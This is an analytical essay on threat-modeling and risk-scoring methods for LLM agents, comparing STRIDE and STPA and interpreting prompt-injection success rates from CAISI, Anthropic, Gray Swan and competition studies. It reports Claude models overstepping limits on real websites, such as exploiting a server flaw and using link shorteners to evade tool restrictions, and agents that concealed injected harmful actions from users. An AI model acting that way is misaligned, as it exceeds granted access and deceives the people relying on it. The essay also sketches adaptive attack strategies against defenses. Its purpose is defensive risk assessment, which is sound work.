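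MAESTRO's supporters don't propose to discard the older methods. Huang calls STRIDE a good starting point that needs significant additions, and an online playbook titled *MAESTRO* describes the method as a complement to OWASP's list of threats to agents. *Securing Agentic AI* (Zambare, Thanikella and Liu, 2025) applies MAESTRO to an agent that monitors a computer network. Shostack, who has a competing product, rates MAESTRO as very hard to learn in his comparison of methods but does not evaluate the quality of the threats it identifies.

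The choice of method may be a secondary problem for many firms. Leath and Huang (2026), in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, complain that developers already have agents in production but threat modeling has not kept up.

### Starting from unsafe commands

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a bigger departure. It comes from research on accidents in aircraft, spacecraft and other complicated machines. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) argues that analysts who examine parts separately will miss some accidents because no part fails in them.

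One of their examples is a ferry service in Washington state. A local rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. Cars on a ferry move with their engines off, so the devices worked as designed and disabled the rental cars during the crossing. The ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

Leveson and Thomas say that examining parts separately works only if the parts behave the same alone as they do together, they don't affect one another through feedback loops, and their interactions can be examined two at a time. An agent violates at least the feedback condition, because its search results influence its next request.

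Their criticism applies only partly to STRIDE. They criticize methods that estimate how likely each component is to fail and then combine the estimates, and STRIDE does neither. But STRIDE per element has no step for finding the dangerous combinations of safe parts that Hernan and colleagues warned about, so the analyst has to notice them unaided.

An analyst who applies STPA to the email assistant begins with losses the firm can't accept. Private information might reach the wrong people, the firm might pay or promise money by mistake, or somebody might miss an important message. She then draws a diagram of who controls what. The employee instructs the assistant, and the assistant commands the search and send tools. Information about the results should flow back.

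Nothing flows back to the employee, so she doesn't learn what the assistant sent in her name. This problem is easier to see here than in the data-flow diagram.

The other problem is that a data-flow diagram doesn't show authority. The supplier's message and the employee's request are both just arrows. Leveson and Thomas distinguish having control from being able to trigger a response. A pilot who declares an emergency obliges air traffic controllers to react but has no authority over them. Likewise, a supplier who sends a message expects the assistant to react but has no authority over the assistant. In these terms, prompt injection is information that the assistant treats as a command.

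Next, the analyst looks for unsafe control actions. These are commands that would lead to a dangerous state in some particular context, if everything else also went badly. Leveson and Thomas list four ways a command can be unsafe:

| The command is unsafe because | At the send tool |
|---|---|
| The controller doesn't give it | The assistant fails to answer a supplier who needs a decision before a shipment leaves |
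| The controller gives it | The assistant sends the contents of the mailbox to a stranger |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The assistant confirms an invoice before it has searched for the approval |
| It stops too soon or goes on too long | The assistant and a supplier's automatic reply answer each other all night |

A single email has no duration, so the last row makes sense only for a whole exchange.

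The last step is to work out what could cause each unsafe command. A stranger's email could contain instructions to send the mailbox, which is the attack the STRIDE analysis found. But an honest supplier could ask for "everything you have on the March order", and the assistant could include in its reply an internal discussion of how much the firm is willing to pay. STPA-Sec, a security variant, keeps the earlier steps and adds deliberate acts to the causes the analyst considers in this last step.

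The four types of unsafe control action may be provably complete, as Leveson and Thomas claim, but they cover only the form of a command. Each unsafe control action must also specify a context, and nobody can list every context in which sending an email would be wrong. STPA therefore doesn't supply the specification that language models lack.

The analyst can decide that the model must not send the mailbox's contents to a stranger, and look for a way to prevent it, without having to predict when the model would do so. The handbook also tells her to keep this threat on her list even if a safeguard already exists, because the safeguard may fail. That is sensible for a component that follows its instructions most of the time but not always.

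### What each method finds

For the email assistant, the results of the two analyses compare roughly as follows:

| Threat | STRIDE per element | STPA |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant sends the mailbox to a stranger | Yes | Yes |
| Someone edits the system prompt file | Yes, as tampering | As a possible cause of a wrong command |
| An outsider poses as a known supplier | Yes, as spoofing | As a possible cause of a wrong command |
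| Administrators read private mail in the log | Yes, as information disclosure | Easy to miss, since the assistant gives no wrong command |
| An honest question draws out an internal discussion | Easy to miss, since nobody is attacking | Yes |
| An urgent message gets no answer | Only if someone blocks the assistant | Yes |
| Two automatic systems answer each other all night | Only as an attack on availability | Yes |

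A careful analyst could fill most of the gaps in either column. For example, *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to software that uses a language model for safety analysis, and finds possible attacks as well as accidents. It treats the model as one of several controllers, along with the automatic checks and the engineer on call. The hazards it identifies include a report emailed with known errors and a system description that someone has tampered with to steer the analysis.

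The table also makes both methods look better than they would in practice, because anyone who works through such an example already knows about prompt injection. The example can't show what a team would have found without that knowledge.

STPA can take a lot of work. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) estimates that a small system with 5 components and 20 control actions could produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 scenarios that might lead to a loss. Leveson and Thomas say that STPA took much less time and money than older safety methods in the comparisons they know of, but they don't name STRIDE among those methods.

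The email assistant is a favorable case because only two of its commands, search and send, matter much. Language models can also do some of the tedious work. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) reports that they were effective at going through a similar checklist, which lists six ways a command can go wrong.

### Harm without an attacker

Four of the seven rows in that table can happen without an attack, including the mailbox, which the assistant could also send by mistake. Shostack's question "What can go wrong?" covers such cases. STRIDE narrows the question because most of its six threats describe something an adversary does.

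*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of harm that occurs without an attack and with every tool working correctly. A calendar agent resolves scheduling conflicts with three tools, which list events, change events and send email. A user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and it clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and discloses the appointment in its email to the user's colleagues.

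They use a version of STPA to anticipate this. They list everyone the agent affects and what each person values, then turn each value into a possible loss. For example, the user values privacy and could lose it, while the other people at the meeting value timely notice and could miss the change. They derive two requirements from these losses: emails must not include private information unless the user has authorized it, and the agent must promptly tell the other attendees about every change. The second requirement concerns something the agent might fail to do, which an analyst looking for attackers has little reason to consider.

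Doshi and colleagues then restate the requirements as rules that ordinary software can check. For example, the next step after each change must be one email to every attendee. They tested the rules in Alloy, a program that searches through all sequences of steps up to a set length. Without the rules, Alloy quickly found sequences that leaked private data, but it found none once the rules were added. The agent could still reschedule a meeting and notify people under the rules.

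This is good evidence that the rules prevent the listed hazards, so long as the labels for private data are correct, but it can't show that the list is complete. The proposal is also limited to agents with a narrow task, on the grounds that precise requirements are difficult to state for a general one. An assistant that handles whatever suppliers ask is probably already too general.

Harm of this kind has also happened in real use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes actions by the company's Claude models on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool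 for fetching web pages. None of these four kinds of action involved an outsider manipulating the model. According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), one model sent a police department a tip about a homicide. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact.

STRIDE per element would be an awkward way to look for such behavior. An analyst would draw the outside websites as external entities, and the checks for an external entity cover someone impersonating it or denying what it did, but not what the system might do to it. With STPA, the analyst could list harm to other people's websites among the losses and then ask when submitting a form or fetching a page would cause it. Someone would still have to think of that loss, but STPA at least includes a step for identifying losses.

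Users of STRIDE can reasonably reply that they can count the model itself among the possible attackers. Using a link shortener to get past a limit is then clearly elevation of privilege. PHANTOM-B also helps, because hallucination, over-reliance and several of its other prompts don't require an attacker.

These remedies work only if analysts don't exclude the problem from the analysis. Nagaraja and Bahsi excluded over-reliance from their study and assumed that the model's outputs were trustworthy. This kept the study focused on attacks, but a wrong answer about a patient's treatment does the same damage whether or not an attacker caused it.

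### How good is the evidence?

There is very little evidence on how well any of these methods finds threats in systems built on language models. Shostack offers no evaluation of PHANTOM-B and says the best way to decide is to try it.

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz built a chatbot on Llama-3-8b, a small open model, that answered questions about a fictional company's products and took in customers' emails. They wrote 50 hostile prompts and ran each three times. The attacks succeeded 80% of the time at first, and 15% of the time after the researchers stripped markup from retrieved documents and put markers around the emails. They don't report rewriting the prompts to get around these repairs.

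The drop from 80% to 15% is evidence about the repairs, but it hardly helps in judging the threat list. The list led them to indirect prompt injection, which was already the best-known threat to such a chatbot. They didn't count the threats the list missed or have someone analyze the same chatbot with ordinary STRIDE.

Their sample attack also shows why diagrams are still worth drawing. The chatbot said it had made an angry customer an administrator, then printed a table of users and passwords. They describe no connection between the chatbot and any real accounts, so it may have made up both. A data-flow diagram would show whether the chatbot could reach the accounts, and therefore whether this was a serious breach or only an embarrassing message.

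STPA has a better record, though it comes from other fields. Leveson and Thomas report that in many comparisons STPA found every scenario that older safety methods found, plus many more. In some, the system had already had an accident that the analysts didn't know about, and only STPA found the cause. Such tests are strong because the analysts can't work backward from the answer. But Leveson is one of STPA's developers, and the comparisons were with fault trees and similar techniques for finding failures, not with STRIDE.

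In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) concludes that STPA can identify causes of hazards that unstructured analysis may miss. Almost any systematic method should be able to do that. Mylius recommends using STPA to complement existing safety practices.

Few controlled studies have compared these methods on systems with language models. Jedrzejewski and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had validated threat modeling methods for such applications in industry. They planned to build a benchmark for judging threat models, then compare their own tool with what their industry partner already used.

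A fair test would give separate teams the same system, assign each team a different method, and compare their lists with problems that were discovered later. Anthropic's cases would suit this well. Teams that hadn't read the report could analyze the test setup as it stood beforehand, and the organizers could check whether any team predicted the link shorteners.

Until someone runs such a test, using both approaches seems the safest choice. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says in its general guidance on cyber risk that it is important to look at both the components and the whole system. For the email assistant, the firm would do the 88 checks for the software and separately examine every command the model can give. It would then have a long list of things that could go wrong, but no indication of how often any of them would happen.

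## How likely is an attack that works only some of the time?

Suppose one malicious email in a hundred makes the email assistant do what a stranger wants. The danger to the firm then depends on how many emails the stranger can send. If every email has the same chance *p* of succeeding, and the result of one has no bearing on the next, the chance of at least one success in *k* emails is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

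The stranger gets nothing only if every email fails. Each email fails with probability 0.99, so a hundred emails all fail with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, which is about 37%. That leaves a 63% chance that at least one works. With 500 emails the chance is above 99%.

The formula is right for throws of a die, but attacks on a language model rarely meet its two conditions, because some wordings work much better than others and attackers learn from their failures. The formula can therefore overestimate or underestimate the chance that an attack succeeds.

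### The same average, different risks

Researchers call the share of attempts that succeed the attack success rate. Suppose 5% of the wordings a stranger might think of work 20% of the time, and the other 95% never work. A wording picked at random still succeeds 1% of the time, because 5% of 20% is 1%. A tester who reports only the average can't distinguish this case from one in which every wording works 1% of the time. But the stranger's chances now depend on what he sends:

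| What the stranger sends | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 100 copies of one wording picked at random | 5% |
| 10 wordings picked at random, 10 copies of each | 37% |
| 100 different wordings picked at random | 63% |
| 10 copies of a wording already known to work | 89% |

A single wording has a 95% chance of being useless, and if it is, sending it 99 more times won't help. The formula gives the right answer for 100 different wordings because each has an independent 5% chance of working.

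Whenever some cases are harder than others and the attacker keeps repeating one attempt, the average chance of at least one success is also lower than the formula gives for the average *p*. Extra attempts don't help on impossible cases, and they soon add little on easy ones, where an earlier attempt has probably already succeeded.

The last row of the table is the most worrying, because a serious attacker doesn't pick wordings at random. He would need to try 100 new wordings on average to get his first success, but he would then have one that works about one time in five. If he can pay for access to the same model, he may not have to send the failures to the firm. He can build a rough copy of the assistant, test wordings on it for a week, and send only the one that works best. The firm's log would then show only one malicious email, and that email would have had a 20% chance of success instead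 of 1%.

The firm's 2,000 assistants all run on one model, which makes the average misleading in another way. Suppose the stranger sends one untested wording to every employee, and the chance that an assistant obeys depends only on the wording. The expected number of successes is 20, but there is a 95% chance that no assistant obeys him and a 5% chance that about 400 do. A plan for cleaning up after 20 incidents would not be much use for 400. If he sent each employee a different wording, the number would almost always be close to 20.

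### Twenty-five attempts at five tasks

In January 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, measured the effect of repeated attempts. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes the tests, which used an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That model is long out of date, so the percentages are of historical interest, but later tests show the same pattern.

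CAISI used AgentDojo, a public set of simulated workplaces from researchers at ETH Zurich. In each trial, the agent had a legitimate task from its user and came across data containing an attacker's instructions. The attack succeeded if the agent completed the attacker's task.

The strongest attack that came with AgentDojo worked 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then had a team write new attacks for the same model. The team developed the attacks on some of the users' tasks and tested them on others, so the attacks could not simply exploit quirks of the tasks they were written for. The best new attack worked 81% of the time. The new attacks also succeeded in the three simulated workplaces the team had not used while writing them. Because the model did not change, the rise from 11% to 81% came entirely from the change in attacks.

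CAISI also looked at five harmful tasks separately. They included sending a harmless email to an untrusted address, running a malicious program, and emailing out the user's five largest files before deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average, and this rose to 80% after 25 attempts at each.

CAISI reports the increase to show, correctly, that testing with one attempt understates the risk. But 80% is far less than the formula predicts. If each attempt independently had a 57% chance of success, the chance of 25 failures in a row would be about one in 1.5 billion, and the average success rate would be almost 100%.

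Differences between tasks can explain the gap. Suppose an attack works 71% of the time on four-fifths of tasks and never on the rest. The average success rate is then 57% for one attempt and 80% after 25 attempts, since by then the only failures left are the tasks where the attack never works. CAISI's results were less tidy, but the rates varied a lot. Running the malicious program was among the easier tasks, while stealing the files had a low success rate.

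CAISI warns against ignoring the file theft just because its success rate is low, since it would do much more damage than a harmless email. An average over the five tasks combines both in one figure. For the email assistant, the firm would want separate figures for forwarding the mailbox and sending a silly reply.

### One model, three settings

Developers usually release a new model with a system card, a document that includes safety test results. Anthropic's *System Card* (February 2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports attack success rates for several kinds of work. Anthropic tested computer use and coding with Shade, an automated tool from the security firm Gray Swan that refines its attacks as it goes. It tested web browsing with its own adaptive attacker. The results below are for the model without additional safeguards and with extended thinking, a mode in which it reasons for longer before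 acting.

| Setting | Success on a single attempt | At least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Operating a computer through its screen | 17.8% | 78.6% of goals within 200 attempts |
| Coding | 0% | 0% of goals within 200 attempts |
| Browsing the web | 0.29% | 2.06% of scenarios within 10 attempts |

Someone who asked how often attacks on Opus 4.6 succeed could get the answer 0% or 78.6%, and both would be correct.

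In the computer-use setting, the formula would again predict practically 100% after 200 attempts. A simple model in which some goals are harder than others does much better. Statisticians often describe such variation with a beta distribution, a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two parameters, *a* and *b*. If each goal has its own fixed success rate drawn from this curve, the average success rate on a first attempt is *a*/(*a* + *b*). After *i* failures at a goal, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is

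*a* / (*a* + *b* + *i*)

With *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 1.4, the first attempt has an 18% chance of success. After one failure, the next attempt has an 11% chance, and after 100 failures, 0.3%. The chance falls because each failure is evidence that the goal is a hard one, not because the attacker has become worse. Under this curve, attempts succeed less than 1% of the time for about 29% of goals and more than half the time for 12%.

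| Attempts | Equal, independent odds | Beta distribution | Anthropic's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 18% | 17.8% |
| 10 | 86% | 50% | |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 74% | |
| 200 | nearly 100% | 79% | 78.6% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 87% | |

On this curve, making ten times as many attempts roughly halves the share of goals that remain unbroken. The risk keeps rising however many attempts are made, but the early attempts add most of it.

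The close match shows that differences between goals are enough to explain the gap, but it isn't strong evidence for this particular curve, because two adjustable parameters can fit almost any two numbers. Shade also changes its attacks as it goes, so a goal's success rate isn't really fixed, and the 87% figure for 1,000 attempts is a guess.

The sample was probably small, too. All the 200-attempt percentages in this test are multiples of 1/14, which suggests that there were 14 goals and that Shade achieved 11 of them. With so few goals, the true share of such goals that Shade could achieve in 200 attempts could plausibly be from 49% to 95%. Anthropic's safeguards, mainly classifiers that look for injections and alert the model, reduced the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%, which would be 8 of 14 goals. The single-attempt rate fell from 17.8% to 9.7%.

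Anthropic says real-world rates would probably be lower, because the test used a strong attacker optimized against Claude in a simplified scenario where the model could always find the injection. That is plausible for a criminal who has never studied the model, but it is less reassuring about an attacker who has.

### What zero successes can rule out

If 200 independent attempts of one kind all fail, the true success rate could still be about 1.5%. At that rate, 200 failures in a row would happen 5% of the time, which is the usual cutoff for a 95% confidence limit. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer and is easier to remember.

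Anthropic's zero in the coding setting is a somewhat different result, because the 200-attempt figure is the share of goals that Shade achieved within 200 attempts. The percentages for older models are all multiples of 2.5, which suggests 40 goals. If Shade failed at all 40, up to about 7% of similar goals could still be achievable within 200 attempts. Shade may also have made as many as 8,000 failed attempts, so its success rate per attempt at these goals was probably far below 1.5%. The right limit depends on whether the firm wants to know about a new goal or about another attempt at a goal Shade has already tried.

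Both limits apply only to attacks like the ones Shade made in February 2026. In May, Shade succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts against Opus 4.8 in a coding environment, or 2.09% with safeguards, according to VentureBeat. Opus 4.8, a newer model, may have been more vulnerable to these attacks. Shade may also have improved, since Anthropic says its attackers keep getting better. We can't tell from the two results which explanation is right, but a firm that had written "0%" in its threat model in February would have had to change it within three months.

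Very small rates are also easy to overinterpret. In the browser test, an attack on Opus 4.6 without extended thinking succeeded in one of 389 scenarios (0.26%) with Anthropic's older safeguards and in three (0.77%) with the updated ones. A difference of two scenarios is weak evidence that the update tripled the risk.

### Fixed attacks and adaptive attackers

Many published defenses looked effective until someone designed attacks specifically against them. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 defenses, some against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get forbidden content out of the model. Most of the defenses had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

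The earlier testers had mostly used fixed attacks (lists of malicious texts that had worked on some other model) or automated searches that nobody had adjusted to the defense. In an adaptive attack, a program repeatedly proposes a text, runs it against the defended model, scores the result and uses the score to propose a better one. In one version, a language model rewrites the most promising texts. In another, a language model that writes the attacks is trained on the scores.

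One defense marks off trusted text with special symbols and tells the model to pay more attention to it. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against this defense as little as 1% of the time, and the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a model that Meta's researchers had trained to resist known injections, the fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time and the adaptive search 96%. Of the four detectors that scan text for injections, the search got past three more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time.

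Keeping a defense secret gives some protection against attackers, but not much. A defense called MELON runs the model a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the model makes the same tool calls, they probably came from an injection. The search beat MELON 76% of the time with no information about how the defense worked and 95% of the time with full information.

Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with more than 500 participants. On a selected subset of cases, the participants together succeeded in every case, compared with 69% for the automated search. So even a good automated attacker's success rate doesn't establish an upper limit on how often attacks can succeed. In their view, failing to break a defense never proves that it works.

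These figures of 90% or more don't measure the chance that a malicious email succeeds. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave the attackers a great deal of computing power, because they wanted to know whether anyone could break the defenses, not how hard it would be. Many of their attackers also received a score after every attempt, whereas a stranger who emails the firm gets only a reply or silence. Their results show that a low success rate for fixed attacks is almost no evidence that determined attackers will fail. That rate may still be a fair estimate for people who copy old attacks from the internet, and the firm will probably get emails from many more of them than from determined attackers.

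The 15% that Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz measured after repairing their chatbot is likewise a figure for fixed attacks.

### 272,000 attempts by the public

The largest recent test was a public competition with $40,000 in prizes, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, at least once against every model. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

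In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent did something harmful and then hid it from the user in its final answer. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, among the more robust models, carried out the harmful action in roughly 1% to 3% of attempts, but hid it in fewer than half of those cases. The rate of harmful actions is more relevant to a firm worried about its mailboxes, because an assistant's admission hardly matters once it has sent the mail to a stranger.

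Participants made about 12,000 attempts against Opus 4.5, and all their successes were in 13 of the 37 scenarios. If they had spread their attempts evenly and each attempt had had a 0.5% chance of success, they would have broken about 30 scenarios. The uneven spread of attempts explains part of the shortfall, but some scenarios were clearly much harder than others.

When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude or GPT model, at least half worked again. An average attempt against Opus 4.5 succeeded about one time in 200, while a proven attack succeeded about one time in two. That gap is wider than the one between 1% and 20% in the example of good and bad wordings. Results on a third or fourth try are harder to predict, because each proven attack might work half the time, or half of them might nearly always work while the rest succeeded once by luck.

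Attacks often worked on other models too, mainly when carried from strong models to weak ones. Those that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against each of the others, while successful attacks on Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model that anyone can download, never worked on Opus 4.5. Practicing on a weak model therefore helps an attacker little if the company uses a strong one. However, he can usually rent access to the strong model and learn a lot by practicing on it directly.

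The attacker's skill also mattered. Dziemian and colleagues found that a few participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. One family of nearly identical attacks, all from one person, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios the organizers had designed and on nine models. The competition's average combines beginners and experts, so it is a poor guide to what the best participant could do to the firm.

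Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for single-message attacks, because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. A real supplier has to guess which tools the assistant has. But "upper bound" is too strong, since a better group of attackers could presumably have achieved higher rates under the same rules. The competition also excluded attacks that unfold over several messages. Dziemian and colleagues say the rates shouldn't be read as frequencies of real attacks.

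CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* concludes that security tests have to keep changing as attackers find new methods. It also reports that some models were much easier to attack than others, and that more capable models weren't always harder to attack. A firm therefore can't assume that upgrading its model will reduce the risk, but it can compare models before choosing one.

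### More recent figures

Attack success rates fell considerably during 2026. No attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5, released in July, in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In a broader Gray Swan test, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8. The browser result is impressive, but it is still consistent with about 2.3% of similar scenarios being breakable with the same effort.

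OpenAI's figures for August are of the same order of magnitude. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that indirect injections succeeded on average in 2.94% to 3.77% of attempts against the three versions of GPT-5.6. Direct attacks by OpenAI's automated attacker succeeded about 0.05% of the time against one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol. The indirect figure, about 75 times as high, is the relevant one for an assistant that reads strangers' mail. TechRepublic also notes that these are shares of test attempts, not probabilities of a breach in actual use.

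Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it includes. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026), however, describes the model as stronger against malicious web pages and tools but weaker against malicious text that staff paste in themselves. An employee who pastes a supplier's message into a chat and asks for a summary might therefore face a higher risk than one who lets the assistant fetch the same message.

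None of these numbers is for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic announced on November 9 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A firm that switches models has to look up or measure the rate for the new one. Opus 4.6, 4.8, 5 and 5.5 and Fable 5.2 all came out between February and November, so a rate reported only for "Claude" is nearly useless.

Inferring a trend from old and new figures is also risky, because testers change their methods. In an earlier browser test, Anthropic gave its attacker 100 attempts per environment, while the test in the February 2026 card allowed 10. Both tests counted successes as a share of the attacks the model encountered, so they excluded cases where the model never opened the malicious page, even though the attack failed in those cases too.

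Reported attack success rates also depend on how a test is scored and which attacks it includes. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred in a Gray Swan test. Anthropic's February card gives 16.5% for the same model at a hundred attempts without extended thinking. Gray Swan and Anthropic had corrected grading errors in the meantime, and the later figure leaves out direct injections. Most of the apparent progress from 63% to 16.5% may therefore have nothing to do with the model.

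### What a usable figure has to state

"Prompt injection: 2%" tells the firm almost nothing. A usable likelihood figure states who the attacker is, how many attempts he gets, the setting, the safeguards, the model version and the date. It also has to define success, and whether the percentage counts attempts or goals. For the email assistant, the security team might fill in these details as follows before testing:

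| Detail | At the email assistant |
|---|---|
| Attacker | A skilled outsider who rents the same model, knows roughly what the assistant does and sees only its replies |
| Attempts | 200 practice attempts per goal on a copy, then 10 emails to the real system |
| Setting | The firm's own system prompt and tools, with a mailbox full of invented mail |
| Safeguards | Every filter and limit that will be switched on in daily use |
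| Model version | The exact version, including its thinking setting |
| Date | The month of the test, and the date by which the team will repeat it |
| Success | Any private message reaches an outside address, whether or not the assistant admits it |

Suppose the testers try 40 different attacks to steal mail and 3 succeed. The team can report a 7.5% success rate for this attacker, with a plausible range of about 2% to 20% for similar attacks. It should also list the 3 successful attacks separately and rerun each one many times, because an attack that works half the time is much more urgent than one that worked once in 200 attempts.

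This figure still assumes that someone makes the attempt. The competition organizers paid people to attack, and Shade attacks whenever a tester runs it, so neither the competition nor Shade can show how many strangers will try to rob this firm next year. The firm would have to estimate that from its own mail logs, incidents at similar firms and the value of its mailboxes to a thief.

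## Can such a risk still be scored and ranked?

After the firm estimates how often attacks on its email assistant succeed, it still has to rank that threat against the others on its list. Analysts usually do this with a score. Most scoring methods were developed for flaws that an attacker can exploit more or less at will, so they are poorly suited to an attack that works once in a hundred emails.

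### Likelihood-by-impact grids

The simplest method is a grid with likelihood along one side and impact along the other. In OWASP's Risk Rating, a common version, the analyst scores eight likelihood items and four impact items from 0 to 9 and averages each group. An average below 3 is low, from 3 to just under 6 is medium, and 6 or more is high. The analyst then looks up the severity:

| | Low likelihood | Medium likelihood | High likelihood |
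|---|---|---|---|
| High impact | Medium | High | Critical |
| Medium impact | Low | Medium | High |
| Low impact | Note | Low | Medium |

*LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to threats against systems built on language models. The eight likelihood items cover the attackers' skill, motive, opportunity and number, how easy the flaw is to discover and to exploit, how widely known it is, and how likely the defenders are to notice an attack. None of them measures the share of attempts that succeed. Ease of exploit comes closest, but the likelihood score is the average of all eight items, so raising one from 0 to 9 adds only about 1.1 points. An attack that almost never works can therefore get nearly the same likelihood score as one that always does.

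Grids can also rank threats in a strange order. In Moia and colleagues' results, an attack that stops a model from using some of its abilities averages 5.8 for both likelihood and impact, so it is rated Medium. Theft of user data averages 6.5 for likelihood and 3.8 for impact, so it is rated High. Yet multiplying the two averages gives about 33 for the first attack and 24 for the theft. The first attack is rated lower because both its averages fall just below the high band, and the grid doesn't account for how close they are.

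Moia and colleagues scored the same threats with CVSS, a more widely used system. The two methods give different labels to 23 of the 52 threats. Theft of user data, for example, is Low in CVSS. Moia and colleagues acknowledge that the scores depend on their interpretation and offer them as references, not exact measurements. They also assumed in every case that the system had a weakness the attacker could exploit. That assumption covers most of what an analyst needs to judge likelihood for a login form, but for a language model the analyst also needs to know how often the exploit works.

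### DREAD

Analysts often pair STRIDE with DREAD, a method in which they rate a threat's damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability, then average the ratings. An attack success rate seems to belong under reproducibility. On a common three-point scale for reproducibility, an attack gets 3 if it works every time, 2 if it works only with the right timing, and 1 if even someone who knows the flaw has trouble repeating it.

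A malicious email that works 1% of the time would get a rating of 1. That is misleading when the attacker can send a hundred emails for almost nothing, because he needs only one to work. The right rating also depends on whether the analyst is considering an average attempt or an attack that has already worked once, which is far more likely to succeed again. The rating has little effect anyway, because raising it from 1 to 3 raises the average of the five items by only 0.4.

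Reproducibility in DREAD concerns whether an attack would work again, but some analysts misread it. In *Threat Modelling and Risk Analysis for Large Language Model (LLM)-Powered Applications*, Tete (2024) used DREAD on a medical chatbot built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Tete rated the reproducibility of one threat, that someone would get in with fake credentials, as High because malicious actors could attempt it. People can attempt almost any attack, so this doesn't show that the attack would work again.

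Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, tested whether vulnerability scoring methods can distinguish between attacks on language models. They scored 56 attacks, eight of each of seven types, with DREAD, CVSS, OWASP's Risk Rating and a decision-tree method called SSVC. The scores varied little between attacks, and the researchers concluded that many of the items these methods assess don't suit such attacks.

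That conclusion is plausible, but the scoring method may have contributed to the result. Three language models rated each item, and the researchers averaged and rounded the ratings, which tends to pull scores together. In a check on nine published software flaws, the models matched the official CVSS ratings exactly for seven. However, they may have seen those ratings in training, while the 56 attacks had no official ratings to recall.

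### CVSS and a flaw in Copilot

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, the base score combines four items about how hard the flaw is to exploit, three about the damage, and one, called scope, about whether the damage extends beyond the vulnerable component. Attack complexity is the natural place to record that an attack is unreliable, but it has only two values, Low and High. An attack that works half the time may well get the same rating as one that works once in 10,000 attempts.

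Under the specification, Low means the attacker can expect repeatable success. A strict reader might therefore choose High for most prompt injections, but in practice analysts look for particular obstacles. An analyst at the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) rated one flaw Low, where another party had rated it High, after finding no race condition, no need for installation-specific secrets and no need to intercept traffic. A model that refuses most of the time presents none of these obstacles.

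In June 2025, Microsoft published a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for office work. The flaw's number in the public catalog of vulnerabilities is CVE-2025-32711. The entry describes it as AI command injection that lets an unauthorized attacker disclose information over a network. Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) gives Microsoft's base score as 9.3. The NVD scored the same flaw 7.5, according to Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). Each score comes with a vector, which is the list of the eight ratings behind it:

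| Item | Microsoft | NVD |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | Network | Network |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Low | Low |
| Privileges required (PR) | None | None |
| User interaction (UI) | None | None |
| Scope (S) | Changed | Unchanged |
| Loss of confidentiality (C) | High | High |
| Loss of integrity (I) | Low | None |
| Loss of availability (A) | None | None |
| Base score | 9.3 (Critical) | 7.5 (High) |

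A security team will see a rating of Critical or High depending on which database it consults. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists Microsoft's score of 9.3, while the other rater's score is 7.5. Neither vector records how often the attack worked. If Microsoft had rated the attack complexity High, its score would also have been 7.5. An unreliable attack can therefore lower Microsoft's score by at most 1.8 points, the same as the gap created by the two raters' disagreement about the damage.

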